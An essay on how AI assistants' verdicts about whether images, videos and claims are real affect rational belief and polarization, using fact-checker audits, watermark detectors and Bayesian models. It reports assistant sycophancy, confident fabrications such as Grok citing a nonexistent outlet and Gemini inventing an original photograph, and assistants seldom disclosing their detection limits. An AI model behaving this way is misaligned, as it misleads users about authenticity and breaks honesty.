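# AI assistants as judges of what is authentic: do they bring rational people together or drive them apart?

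## What are people asking when they ask an AI assistant whether something is real?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answer questions in ordinary language, and most can also take in photos, videos and documents. People have begun to ask them whether something they came across online is real. On the social network X, anyone can do this publicly by tagging Grok, the platform's own assistant, in a reply, and Grok posts its answer underneath. Whether such answers bring people who disagree closer together or drive them further apart depends on what they ask, what answer they get and how much weight they give it.

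An exchange from June 2025 illustrates most of the difficulties. In the first days of the war between Israel and Iran, an X user posted an AI-made clip of a wrecked airport, presented it as Ben Gurion Airport in Tel Aviv, insisted that it was not AI-made and dared others to check with Grok. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, a study by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that the uploader tagged Grok himself and that Grok's answer contradicted him. Other users still asked Grok 353 times and got 312 answers, which were inconsistent. Sometimes within the same minute, one user read that the airport was intact and another that strikes had damaged it. Other answers placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

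Grok was still changing its verdict on the same item in 2026, with no new information in between. *Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026), an audit by the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es and the University of Jaén, documents this in viral posts from that year's football World Cup.

### Three questions in one

Someone who asks "Is this real?" may be asking about an item's origin (whether an AI system made it), alteration (whether somebody changed a genuine recording) or caption (whether it shows the event, place and time given in the post). The airport clip was AI-made and had a false caption. DFRLab also found recycled footage from an older war circulating that June, which was genuine and perhaps unaltered but had a false caption. An AI-made illustration can have an accurate caption if its poster openly labels it as AI-made.

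An assistant can answer a different question from the one the user asked. In September 2026 a picture of Elon Musk balancing cutlery on a finger at a White House state dinner spread on X. The dinner took place, but somebody had altered a Getty photographer's original photo. In *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, Novak (2026) showed the altered version to four assistants. Grok replied "Yes, the photo is real", citing the date, the room and the guests. Those facts about the dinner more or less support the caption, but have no bearing on whether anyone had edited Musk's hand. ChatGPT and Gemini called the picture fake, and Copilot found too little evidence either way.

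Two people can disagree about whether a picture is "real" when one is asking about the pixels and the other about the event. Evidence will not settle their disagreement, because they are not arguing about the same claim. An authenticity verdict is an assistant's answer to whether an item is real, AI-made, altered or miscaptioned. It can bring people together or divide them only on a claim they are both considering.

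Nearly everyone who asks Grok to verify a post types only "is this true?", without stating the claim they want checked. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) collected 47,899 such verification queries from January and February 2026 and used a language model to sort the answered ones by what was in dispute, based on the post being questioned. In 89.8% of cases the dispute was over a stated fact. In 4.6% it was over whether someone had really said the quoted words, and in 5% over whether an image or video was authentic, a category that combines questions about origin, alteration and captions. The 5% figure is probably too low, because the search terms included "is this true" and "is this correct" but not "is this real". Some people already have their answer and tag Grok to mock a poster, and the model classed about a quarter of all the queries as rhetorical or as containing no question.

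### How an assistant reaches a verdict

An assistant can inspect the picture itself. Novak (2026), in *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem*, asked Claude about a viral image that AI had probably generated. Claude leaned towards calling it a real photo, citing the natural focus fall-off, the consistent light and shadow, and the anatomically correct hands. Novak then counted six fingers on one of the hands. Even if the hands had been correct, the reasoning would have been weak, because a good image generator also gets light and focus right.

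The assistant can also search for reports. This works well when somebody has already checked the item. X eventually added a community note, a short correction that users write and other users rate, to the airport clip. Grok began citing the note within about a minute and cited it 67 times as a reason to call the video inauthentic, although a few answers still called the clip real. Searching misleads when the reports are about the event and not the clip. DFRLab describes an AI-made video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv that Grok accepted as authentic based on real coverage by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The fake was plausible because Iran had fired missiles at Israel.

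The remaining way to check a file is to read its provenance mark, an invisible watermark or signed record that shows which tool made or edited it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company attaches both kinds to its images. The signed record follows an open standard called C2PA and can hold a detailed history of the file, but a screenshot or format change may remove it. The watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID, is embedded in the pixels and survives more changes to the file, but it holds less information.

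Gemini can check for these marks in an ordinary chat. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a user uploads a file and asks something like "Is this a real video?", and the app looks for a SynthID watermark and a signed record. A watermark means that Google's AI made or edited at least part of the file. Gemini recognises only Google's own output, so a file without a watermark could still have come from another company's AI. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a separate public detector that also covers partners such as OpenAI and NVIDIA. When Novak tried Gemini on the six-fingered picture, it found no watermark and replied that the image might still be AI-generated.

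A provenance mark is therefore good evidence that a particular tool was used to make a file, but poor evidence about anything else. OpenAI warns that a detected signal does not show how much of the content its tools produced, or whether the content appears in the right context. A mark is also close to useless for checking whether a caption is accurate. A missing signal does not show that a file was made without those tools, because editing or compression may have destroyed the signal.

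Users often can't tell which route an assistant took to its verdict. Only 30.4% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave only a verdict. Users deciding how far to trust an answer usually have little to go on besides the assistant's reputation.

### Who asks Grok, and what happens next

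*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the fullest picture of ordinary use. It covers a sample of 169,137 pairs of a user's prompt and Grok's reply, from March 7, 2025, when Grok became available in X's threads, to May 28. About 122,000 users wrote the prompts. Slightly more than half of the prompts were in languages other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic, and four in five were replies to existing posts.

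A language model sorted the prompts by purpose. General requests for information made up 36.6%, verification 17.8%, debate 12.5% and humour 9.9%. These shares are approximate because the model's labels agreed only moderately with those of two human annotators. Politics was the most common topic, at 38%, just ahead of entertainment.

Most of these conversations end after one reply from Grok. The median reply got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, and 76.8% of the users appeared in the data with a single prompt. That percentage may overstate how many people asked only once. DFRLab counted about 450,000 posts by Grok in four days of June 2025, so a sample of 169,137 from twelve weeks is probably a small part of the traffic, and someone who asked ten times could easily appear in it once. Sampling is less likely to explain the small audiences. Although Grok answers in public, its verdict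 mostly reaches the person who asked.

Two people who disagree about a clip will usually get separate answers from an assistant, and as the airport clip showed, those answers may differ. They also arrive well before any human correction. Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to reply, while the first community note that readers could see appeared a median of 21 hours after the post. But in the summer of 2026, Maldita.es got answers to only 107 of its 278 queries. The X data cannot show whether anybody believed the verdicts, because neither Bobek and colleagues nor Wack and Warren observed users' beliefs. Public threads are also a poor guide to the long private chats in which people may press an assistant repeatedly.

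### Credence and Bayes' rule

To say what a verdict ought to do to someone's belief, one needs a way to measure belief. A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The credence before a piece of evidence is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the credence that the claim is true divided by the credence that it is false. A credence of 0.8 is odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. For a claim H and evidence E:

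$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. If good fakes have natural lighting about as often as photographs do, the ratio is near 1, which is why Claude's remarks about light and focus were such weak evidence.

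Suppose an assistant answers "real" for 80% of genuine clips and 20% of fabricated ones, and "not real" for the rest. We invented these numbers for illustration. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.2 = 4 for "real" and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for "not real". A sceptic starts with a credence of 0.20 that a certain clip is genuine (odds of 0.25), and a believer starts with 0.80 (odds of 4). Both know and accept the assistant's record. If they read "real", the sceptic's odds become 0.25 × 4 = 1, a credence of 0.50, and the believer's become 4 × 4 = 16, a credence of 0.94.

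| Verdict each one reads | Sceptic | Believer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Both read "real" | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Both read "not real" | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Sceptic reads "not real", believer reads "real" | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

### What counts as polarization, and as rational

People use "polarization" for almost any stubborn disagreement. In the strict sense, belief polarization occurs only when two people's credences in the same claim move in opposite directions and end further apart. Only the last row of the table meets this definition. When both people read "real", they still disagree afterwards, but they are slowly converging, because the gap has narrowed and more evidence of the same kind would keep narrowing it. If both had thought the assistant worthless, their credences would have stayed at 0.20 and 0.80, and their disagreement would have persisted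 unchanged.

A gap can even widen without polarization in this sense. If one person starts at a probability of 0.01 and another at 0.20, and both read "real" from the same assistant, they might move to about 0.04 and 0.50. The gap has more than doubled, but both people think the claim more likely than before, and further verdicts of "real" would eventually bring them together.

A person is "rational" here if they update by Bayes' rule on their own prior and the evidence they actually received. A rational person can't make up a likelihood ratio to protect a favourite conclusion, but they can start with an unreasonable prior and end up with false beliefs. Before the community note appeared, 31% of Grok's answers accepted the airport clip as damage in Tel Aviv. A believer who received one of those answers, and who took Grok to be as good as the assistant in the example, would have correctly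 updated from 0.80 to 0.94 and ended up further from the truth. Polarization among people who all update correctly is called rational polarization.

The odds form also shows how rational polarization could arise. If two people read the same verdict and give it the same likelihood ratio, both credences rise or both fall. For their credences to move in opposite directions, they must either read different verdicts or give the same verdict ratios on opposite sides of 1. AI assistants might cause both. People trust them to very different degrees, and a user who thinks an assistant is wrong more often than right will count its "real" as a reason for doubt. Assistants are also prone to sycophancy, the tendency to move an answer towards what the user believes or wants, beyond what the evidence supports. A sceptic and a believer who ask about the same clip may therefore get different verdicts. The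 question is whether rational people who consult AI assistants about authenticity under these conditions will come to agree or move apart, and, if they do agree, whether they will agree on the truth.

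## How often are the verdicts right?

Applying Bayes' rule to an authenticity verdict requires two figures, the share of fakes the assistant flags and the share of genuine items it flags by mistake. The earlier example assumed 80% and 20%. When journalists and fact-checkers tested real assistants in 2026, the assistants missed most of the fake videos but did fairly well on written claims. The second figure is harder to find because the testers mostly chose items they already knew to be false.

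### Fake videos

*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. In January 2026, NewsGuard published results for Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini on videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Analysts made 20 videos, each illustrating a false claim that had already spread. They asked each assistant "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about every video, which gives 40 answers per assistant. Sora puts a small moving logo on its videos, so the analysts tested copies with and without it.

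| Assistant | Missed, no visible logo | Missed, visible logo | Admitted it could not detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 | 0% | 10% |

The misses in this table include refusals, which NewsGuard counted because a refusal doesn't tell the user that the video is AI-made. NewsGuard gives only the combined figure, so the share of videos that the assistants called real could be lower than the miss rate. The assistants still made plenty of errors. All three accepted a video of a Delta employee throwing a passenger off a plane for wearing a "Make America Great Again" hat. ChatGPT and Gemini both said that news sources supported a video of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old. Grok noticed the logo on one video and attributed the clip to "Sora News", an outlet that does not exist.

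OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT's answers seldom mentioned this. Google replied that it had announced verification only for content from its own AI. On that narrower task, Gemini recognised all five images that NewsGuard had made with Google's image generator, even without a visible mark. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because Gemini checks for Google's invisible watermark.

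NewsGuard included no genuine videos, so the test does not measure how often assistants call real videos fake. An assistant that called everything fake would have had a perfect score. Forty answers about 20 videos are also too few to rank Grok against ChatGPT. NewsGuard did not name the model versions, so the figures apply to whichever versions were running around January 2026.

People have trouble with this task too. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports for the research group Epoch AI that US adults identified images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from generators released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. These were still images, so the results are only loosely comparable to those for NewsGuard's videos, but people who distrust an assistant's judgment have little reason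 to prefer their own.

### Viral posts, before and after a fact check

NewsGuard made its own fakes, whereas the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact used claims that were already circulating, and published its results in August 2026. Starting in February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, once just before their article came out and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. A single recorded error can cover several models.

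Many of the errors were about where an image or video came from. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight, and ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israeli missile defences. Other errors were about captions. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified a Corpus Christi procession in Poland as a protest in Southampton. In the list's one clear false alarm about AI, Gemini 3.1 Pro called footage of a real market fire in 2020 AI-generated, and it repeated the mistake after the fact check appeared.

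Publication helped in some cases. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected its answer. Grok used Full Fact's article to correct its answer about an AI-made image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro continued to call the image real. Grok also withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

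OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact tested the models through an API, a connection meant for software developers, which OpenAI said was not the normal ChatGPT experience. OpenAI also said that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files. That objection seems fair for questions about origin, because an assistant that gets only a link may never see the picture. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, so the retest shows little about how Gemini would have handled the claims when they were new.

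Full Fact reports a number of errors but not how many answers it collected, so we can't calculate an error rate from its test. The audit by Maldita.es and the University of Jaén does provide enough data to calculate one, for Grok as it ran on X during the 2026 World Cup. The audit drew on 766 queries about 46 viral items, in posts from June 13 to July 20. The researchers compared 317 of Grok's verdicts with fact checks that Maldita.es had published. Of those verdicts, 107 were replies to the researchers' own questions and 210 were replies to other users.

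Grok was right in 190 of the 317 (59.9%), wrong in 85 and partly right in 42. A few items drew a large share of the replies, and counting each item equally raises the average to 66.8%. Grok did much better on written claims, including those that came with a picture or in a screenshot, where it was right 69 times out of 72 (95.8%), than on images and videos, where it was right 121 times out of 245 (49.4%). The most common mistake was failing to detect AI generation or digital alteration, which accounted for 81 of the 127 answers that were wrong or only partly right. For example, Grok replied that an AI-made video of a dog in a Brazil shirt seemed real.

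Grok did not improve noticeably once a fact check was available, a less encouraging result than Full Fact's. Its reply rate also fell, from 54.9% of the team's queries about posts from June to 25.6% of those about posts from July, and the data do not show why.

### Written claims

The most favourable result comes from a test that used only written claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, reports an experiment by the American broadcaster and NewsGuard. The researchers took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each, they wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the narrative was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July they put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access.

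On average, the chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it opened with an accurate reply or a challenge to the premise, analysed the claim or its sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Answers that did only some of this were labelled "muddled" and counted as failures. Every chatbot rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

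NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. In this comparison, it counted only complete failures, meaning answers that did not challenge the falsehood at all and first pages of search results whose only relevant links repeated it. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than either. Microsoft Bing's summaries missed most of the false narratives, while Google's caught most of them. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many "failed" answers still gave useful context and links.

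All the narratives were false, so suspicion raises a chatbot's score on this test, as it does on NewsGuard's. But the questions were misleading in half the cases, and the chatbots mostly resisted them. The gap between this result and the one for Sora videos is too large for scoring alone to explain, and Maldita.es found a similar gap within a single assistant.

A likely explanation is that an assistant can search for a written claim using the words of the question. If a fact-checker has dealt with the monastery story, the assistant can find the article that way. For a new video, it must either judge the pixels, which assistants do badly, or guess which event the video is supposed to show and search for that. The second approach led Grok to accept the faked video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Breaking news also tends to have many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Morgan Wack,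 co-author of the study of Grok queries described earlier, told NPR about a working paper which found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers under those conditions.

### What a verdict is worth when its accuracy is known

Grok's score of 49% on fake images could still be better than guessing, depending on how often it also flags genuine ones. Its flag would be strong evidence of a fake if it flagged almost no genuine pictures, but worthless if it flagged half of them. The score covers only fakes, so it doesn't show which is the case.

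The following example is ours. Suppose an assistant flags 22.5% of AI-made clips, as Gemini did in NewsGuard's test, and also wrongly flags 5% of real ones. The 5% is an assumption, since NewsGuard tested no real clips. We also assume that the assistant answers "not AI" whenever it does not flag a clip, and ignore refusals. A user starts with a credence of 0.50 that a clip is AI-made, which is odds of 1. The likelihood ratio of "not AI" for the claim that the clip is AI-made is

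$$\frac{P(\text{"not AI"} \mid \text{AI-made})}{P(\text{"not AI"} \mid \text{real})} = \frac{0.775}{0.95} \approx 0.82$$

If the assistant says the item is not AI-made, the odds that it is AI-made fall from 1 to 0.82, and the user's credence falls from 0.50 to about 0.45. If the assistant says "AI-made", the ratio is 0.225/0.05 = 4.5 and the credence rises to 0.82. An "AI-made" verdict is therefore fairly informative, while a reassuring one is nearly uninformative.

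The size of the difference depends on the false-alarm rate:

| Real clips wrongly flagged | Credence in "AI-made" after a flag | Credence in "AI-made" after "not AI" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The last column barely changes. Even an assistant that never raised a false alarm could bring the credence down only to 0.44, because it misses 77.5% of the fakes. A "not AI" verdict therefore offers little reassurance, whatever the unknown false-alarm rate on real clips turns out to be. The value of a flag, however, depends heavily on that rate. Grok flagged only 5% of the videos without a logo, and if it also flagged 5% of real clips, neither of its verdicts would carry any information.

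Suppose the user wrongly believes that the assistant is right 90% of the time on both fakes and real clips. A verdict of "not AI" then has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and lowers the user's credence that the clip is fake from 0.50 to 0.10. The assistant's true record justifies lowering it only to 0.45. The user calculates correctly but from a false belief about the assistant's accuracy, and an assistant that rarely mentions its limits does little to correct that belief.

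### Provenance marks

A provenance mark can give much stronger evidence than an assistant's impression of a picture. Google opened its watermark detector, SynthID.com, to the public in October 2026 (Kohli, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026). Its partners include OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that support for Apple is on the way.

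Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, relays the site's own explanation that it reports only whether it detected a watermark in an uploaded file and, for video and audio, which segments carry one. Google concedes that in very rare cases the detector finds a watermark in a file that never had one.

The site publishes no figure for "very rare", but Rijo cites an October 2025 paper in which Google DeepMind researchers tested a version of the image watermark meant for outside partners. Even after the transformations that damaged the mark most, the detector recognised 99.72% of marked images, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A detection therefore has a likelihood ratio of nearly 1,000 in favour of the image carrying the mark. These figures come from Google's own testing, and the public site may perform differently. But even a ratio a tenth as large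 would be far higher than that of any assistant judging by eye.

Around the beginning of December, pictures spread that appeared to show Donald Trump kissing a blonde woman on a golf course, with captions identifying her as his assistant Natalie Harp. Novak (2026), in *That’s Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, ran them through two general detectors, which look for typical traces of AI. ZeroGPT rated the image "93% real", and imagedetector.com also rated it real, with high confidence. But SynthID.com found a watermark from OpenAI's tools. Two people using different tools could have reached opposite verdicts, though the watermark was stronger evidence than the detectors' ratings. The captions were also wrong, and anyone could see this without a detector by comparing the woman with photos of Harp.

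### A mark shows processing, not deception

A SynthID watermark does not prove that a picture is fake, even if it "almost guarantees that a media file was generated by AI", as Simons writes. A family photo from the end of November shows why.

On November 28, 2026, the US congressman Ro Khanna posted a picture on X of himself and his father watching a football game on television. Users soon attached a community note. According to Marsden's *Ro Khanna Admits Using AI on Football Photo After Community Note*, the note called the image AI-generated and cited OpenAI's official verification tool. Khanna replied that AI had only blurred family photos in the picture, for privacy, and posted a second version with those photos blocked out.

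Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) checked both versions. OpenAI's tool found a SynthID watermark in the first and none in the second. Hive, a general detector, rated the second unlikely to contain AI-generated content. Neither result would be conclusive alone, since an unmarked file can still be AI-made and general detectors make mistakes. But one would expect an unmarked version of the same scene if Khanna's explanation was true, and Lead Stories accepted his explanation.

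The note was based on a correct reading of the tool's result, but it overstated what the result showed. OpenAI's verification page offers to check whether a file "was processed by" its tools, and blurring a picture frame counts as processing. OpenAI also cautions on its help page that a detected signal does not identify who made the content or why. The mark in Khanna's photo was strong evidence that OpenAI's software had handled the file, but much weaker evidence that the scene never happened, which is what most readers would have concluded from the note.

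We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much weaker. In this example, again ours, 40% of the fabricated pictures in circulation carry a readable mark, and so do 2% of the pictures of real scenes, because their owners used AI to blur or tidy something. The likelihood ratio for fabrication when a mark is found is then 0.40/0.02 = 20. Someone who thought beforehand that fabrication had a probability of 0.5 would move to about 0.95. But few people have any reason to fabricate a picture of themselves watching football with their father, so someone might start at 0.05 instead. They would end up at about 0.51, which is too low to justify stating flatly that the image is AI-generated. If people routinely edit real photos with AI, so that 10% of those photos carry a mark, the ratio drops to 4.

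### Finding no mark proves little

SynthID.com, like Gemini's own check, cannot recognise the output of companies that do not use the watermark. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, tested it on a crude Grok-generated image of Trump with a McDonald's mascot. The result was "not detected", since Grok's maker is not a partner.

Coverage among the partners also has gaps. OpenAI began adding SynthID to images only in May 2026 and to audio in July, so older files from its tools lack the watermark. According to its help page, coverage still varies by product, model and file type.

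Suppose that 40% of circulating fakes carry a readable mark and that no real clip does. Finding no mark then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/1 = 0.6 for the claim that the clip is fake, which lowers a credence of 0.50 to 0.375. The user learns more from this than from the assistant's "not AI", but not enough to be reassured. If 90% of fakes carried a mark, the credence would fall to 0.09. A missing mark is therefore strong evidence only when nearly all AI tools add one. The share of fakes with marks is probably lower for deliberate deception than for AI images in general, because someone who wants to deceive has a reason to choose a tool that leaves no mark.

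Even when an assistant reads a mark correctly, it may add false claims about the image. Gemini correctly told Novak that another picture, which showed Trump and the Texas attorney general Ken Paxton with the same mascot, was AI-generated or edited. It also said that the original photograph, without the mascot, was taken in March 2024 at Trump's golf club in West Palm Beach. But Gizmodo had generated the whole scene with Gemini and could find no such photograph. When asked for the original, Gemini gave a link that instead showed the two men shaking hands.

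### Newer models and guessing

Novak's trials give some evidence of how assistants behaved in autumn 2026, but each was a single attempt on a striking image. None of the four larger tests covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon, which were among the strongest models in November 2026. Their makers may have improved image checking since the summer, and Google's reply to Full Fact suggests that at least Gemini's website does better than the older models. NewsGuard's 95% is not a reliable figure for Grok's miss rate today. But a generally stronger model has not necessarily solved the problem, because a good fake may contain little for any model to notice.

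How often a model guesses when it does not know the answer matters for authenticity verdicts. The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures this across a broad range of topics, though with factual questions and not images. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

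These differences affect how often a model's answers are right. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. If it guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest and declines the others, then out of 100 questions it gets 58 right, gets about 5 wrong and declines about 37, so about 93% of its answers are right. A model that also got 58 right but guessed wrongly on 59% of the rest would get about 25 wrong, so only about 70% of its answers would be right. We did this arithmetic ourselves, and the second model is hypothetical. GPT-6.2 Astra answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon on the same benchmark, so its answers are right more often than the second model's would be.

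Nobody has shown that models guess about pictures as often as they guess about facts. But the comparison suggests reading NewsGuard's scores differently, because they count a refusal as a failure, while for someone updating by Bayes' rule a refusal is much better than a confident mistake. If an assistant refuses equally often on fakes and on real clips, the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change any user's credence. Copilot's refusal to judge the altered Musk picture was less helpful than a correct verdict of "fake", but less harmful than Grok's verdict of "real".

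## How should a rational person weigh one verdict from a source of unknown reliability?

The calculations so far assumed that the user has a definite belief about how often the assistant errs. Most people who ask about a clip have only a hunch about whether it is real, a vaguer hunch about how reliable the assistant is, and a single verdict that bears on both. Someone who is almost sure that a clip is fake and is told it is real has some reason to be less sure, and also some reason to trust the assistant less. A source-reliability model is a Bayesian model that uses the verdict to make both adjustments at once.

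### A source that is either right or random

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, devised one of the simplest of these models for scientists who do not know whether an instrument works. They developed it further in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*.

To apply the model to an assistant, let H be the claim that a clip is real, R the claim that the assistant is reliable, and E the report "real". A reliable assistant is always right, while an unreliable one is a randomizer, which answers "real" with probability a whether the clip is genuine or fake. The user starts with a credence h that the clip is real and a trust r, the credence that the assistant is reliable. The model treats H and R as independent before the report, so learning only that the assistant was reliable would not change h.

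There are four possible situations:

| Situation | Probability beforehand | Chance of "real" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clip, reliable assistant | hr | 1 | hr |
| Real clip, randomizer | h(1−r) | a | h(1−r)a |
| Fake clip, reliable assistant | (1−h)r | 0 | 0 |
| Fake clip, randomizer | (1−h)(1−r) | a | (1−h)(1−r)a |

The report "real" rules out the third situation. The user rescales the remaining products so that they add up to 1. The new credence that the clip is real is the share of the first two rows:

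$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{h\,(r + (1-r)a)}{h\,(r + (1-r)a) + (1-h)(1-r)a}$$

The new trust is the share of the first row alone. The two randomizer rows add up to (1−r)a, which gives

$$P(R \mid E) = \frac{hr}{hr + (1-r)a}$$

The likelihood ratios behind these formulas are simpler:

$$\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} = 1 + \frac{r}{(1-r)a} \qquad\qquad \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid \text{not } R)} = \frac{h}{a}$$

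The second ratio determines whether trust rises. A reliable assistant says "real" exactly when the clip is real, so the user expects it to say so with probability h. A randomizer says "real" with probability a. Trust rises if h is greater than a, because a reliable assistant was then more likely than a randomizer to give this answer, and falls if h is smaller. For the answer "not real" the ratio is (1−h)/(1−a), so trust rises when h is below a.

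### One verdict, two users

In our own example, a is 0.5 and two users both start with a trust of 0.6. The believer has a credence of 0.8 that a clip is real, the sceptic has 0.2, and the assistant tells both of them "real".

| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Real clip, reliable assistant | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Real clip, randomizer | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Fake clip, randomizer | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Total probability of "real" | 0.68 | 0.32 |
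| New credence that the clip is real | 0.64/0.68 = 0.94 | 0.16/0.32 = 0.50 |
| New trust in the assistant | 0.48/0.68 = 0.71 | 0.12/0.32 = 0.38 |

An assistant that is perfect with probability 0.6 and otherwise tosses a fair coin is right 80% of the time, so its verdict of "real" again has a likelihood ratio of 4. The gap between the two people's beliefs narrows from 0.60 to 0.44, and their beliefs are the same as in the earlier example of an assistant with a known accuracy of 80%.

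But their trust in the assistant, which was equal, now differs by 0.33. Neither user has made a mistake. The believer's best explanation for the verdict is that a reliable assistant got it right, while the sceptic's is that a randomizer happened to output "real" for a fake.

The difference in trust matters as soon as the two users ask about something else. Suppose both have a credence of 0.50 that a second clip, on an unrelated subject, is real, and the same assistant again says "real". The believer, with a trust of 0.71, goes to 0.85, and the sceptic, with 0.38, goes to 0.69. They now disagree about the second clip because of the same verdict that reduced their disagreement about the first.

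Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show that the first half of this pattern holds in general. The ratio for the clip is above 1 whenever the user has any trust, and h does not appear in it. Two people who read "real" will therefore both raise their credence, however different their starting credences and levels of trust. One report cannot polarize belief in this model, although conflicting reports from different sources can.

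However, one report can polarize trust. If two people's credences in the claim lie on opposite sides of *a*, the ratio for trust is above 1 for one person and below 1 for the other. Their trust then moves in opposite directions and ends further apart, unless the person whose trust rises started with less.

### Does a failing assistant behave like a randomizer?

The model calls an unreliable assistant a "randomizer", but requires only that its answer does not depend on the truth. An assistant that calls nearly everything real meets that condition, with a close to 1. The model therefore does not require a to be 0.5, as in a coin toss, which would be a poor description of assistants that missed most of the fake videos without a logo in NewsGuard's test.

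If we change a to 0.9 and keep everything else the same, the believer moves to 0.91 after "real" and the sceptic to 0.40. Trust falls for both, to 0.57 and 0.25. The believer trusts the assistant less even though it agreed with them, because an unreliable assistant was more likely than a reliable one to say "real". If the assistant says "not real", trust rises for both, to 0.75 for the believer and 0.92 for the sceptic. So agreement does not always raise trust. It does when a is 0.5, but a user who suspects an assistant of calling everything real should trust it more when it says something is not real.

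The assumption is weaker when a source is biased. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) points out that existing reliability models leave bias out, and that biased sources make predictable errors. This hardly matters for a single claim, because a fully biased source affirms whatever suits its side, which makes it a randomizer with *a* equal to 1 or 0 for that claim.

A problem arises when the user applies what they learned to another claim. Young and de‐Wit imagine a politician who keeps defending the party's disastrous policies. Someone who tracks only reliability would expect this politician to be wrong about a successful policy too, and so to criticise it, but someone who had noticed the bias would expect praise. An assistant that favours one party, or whatever its user believes, would likewise need a different value of a for different claims or users.

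The other half of the idealization, that a reliable source is never wrong, is harder to defend. If a user learns for certain that a clip is fake after the assistant called it real, then h is 0 and trust drops to 0 permanently. No assistant could meet that standard. Reliability also varies with the kind of question. In the World Cup audit, Grok did far better on written claims than on images and videos, so trust it earned on written claims should not carry over to images and videos.

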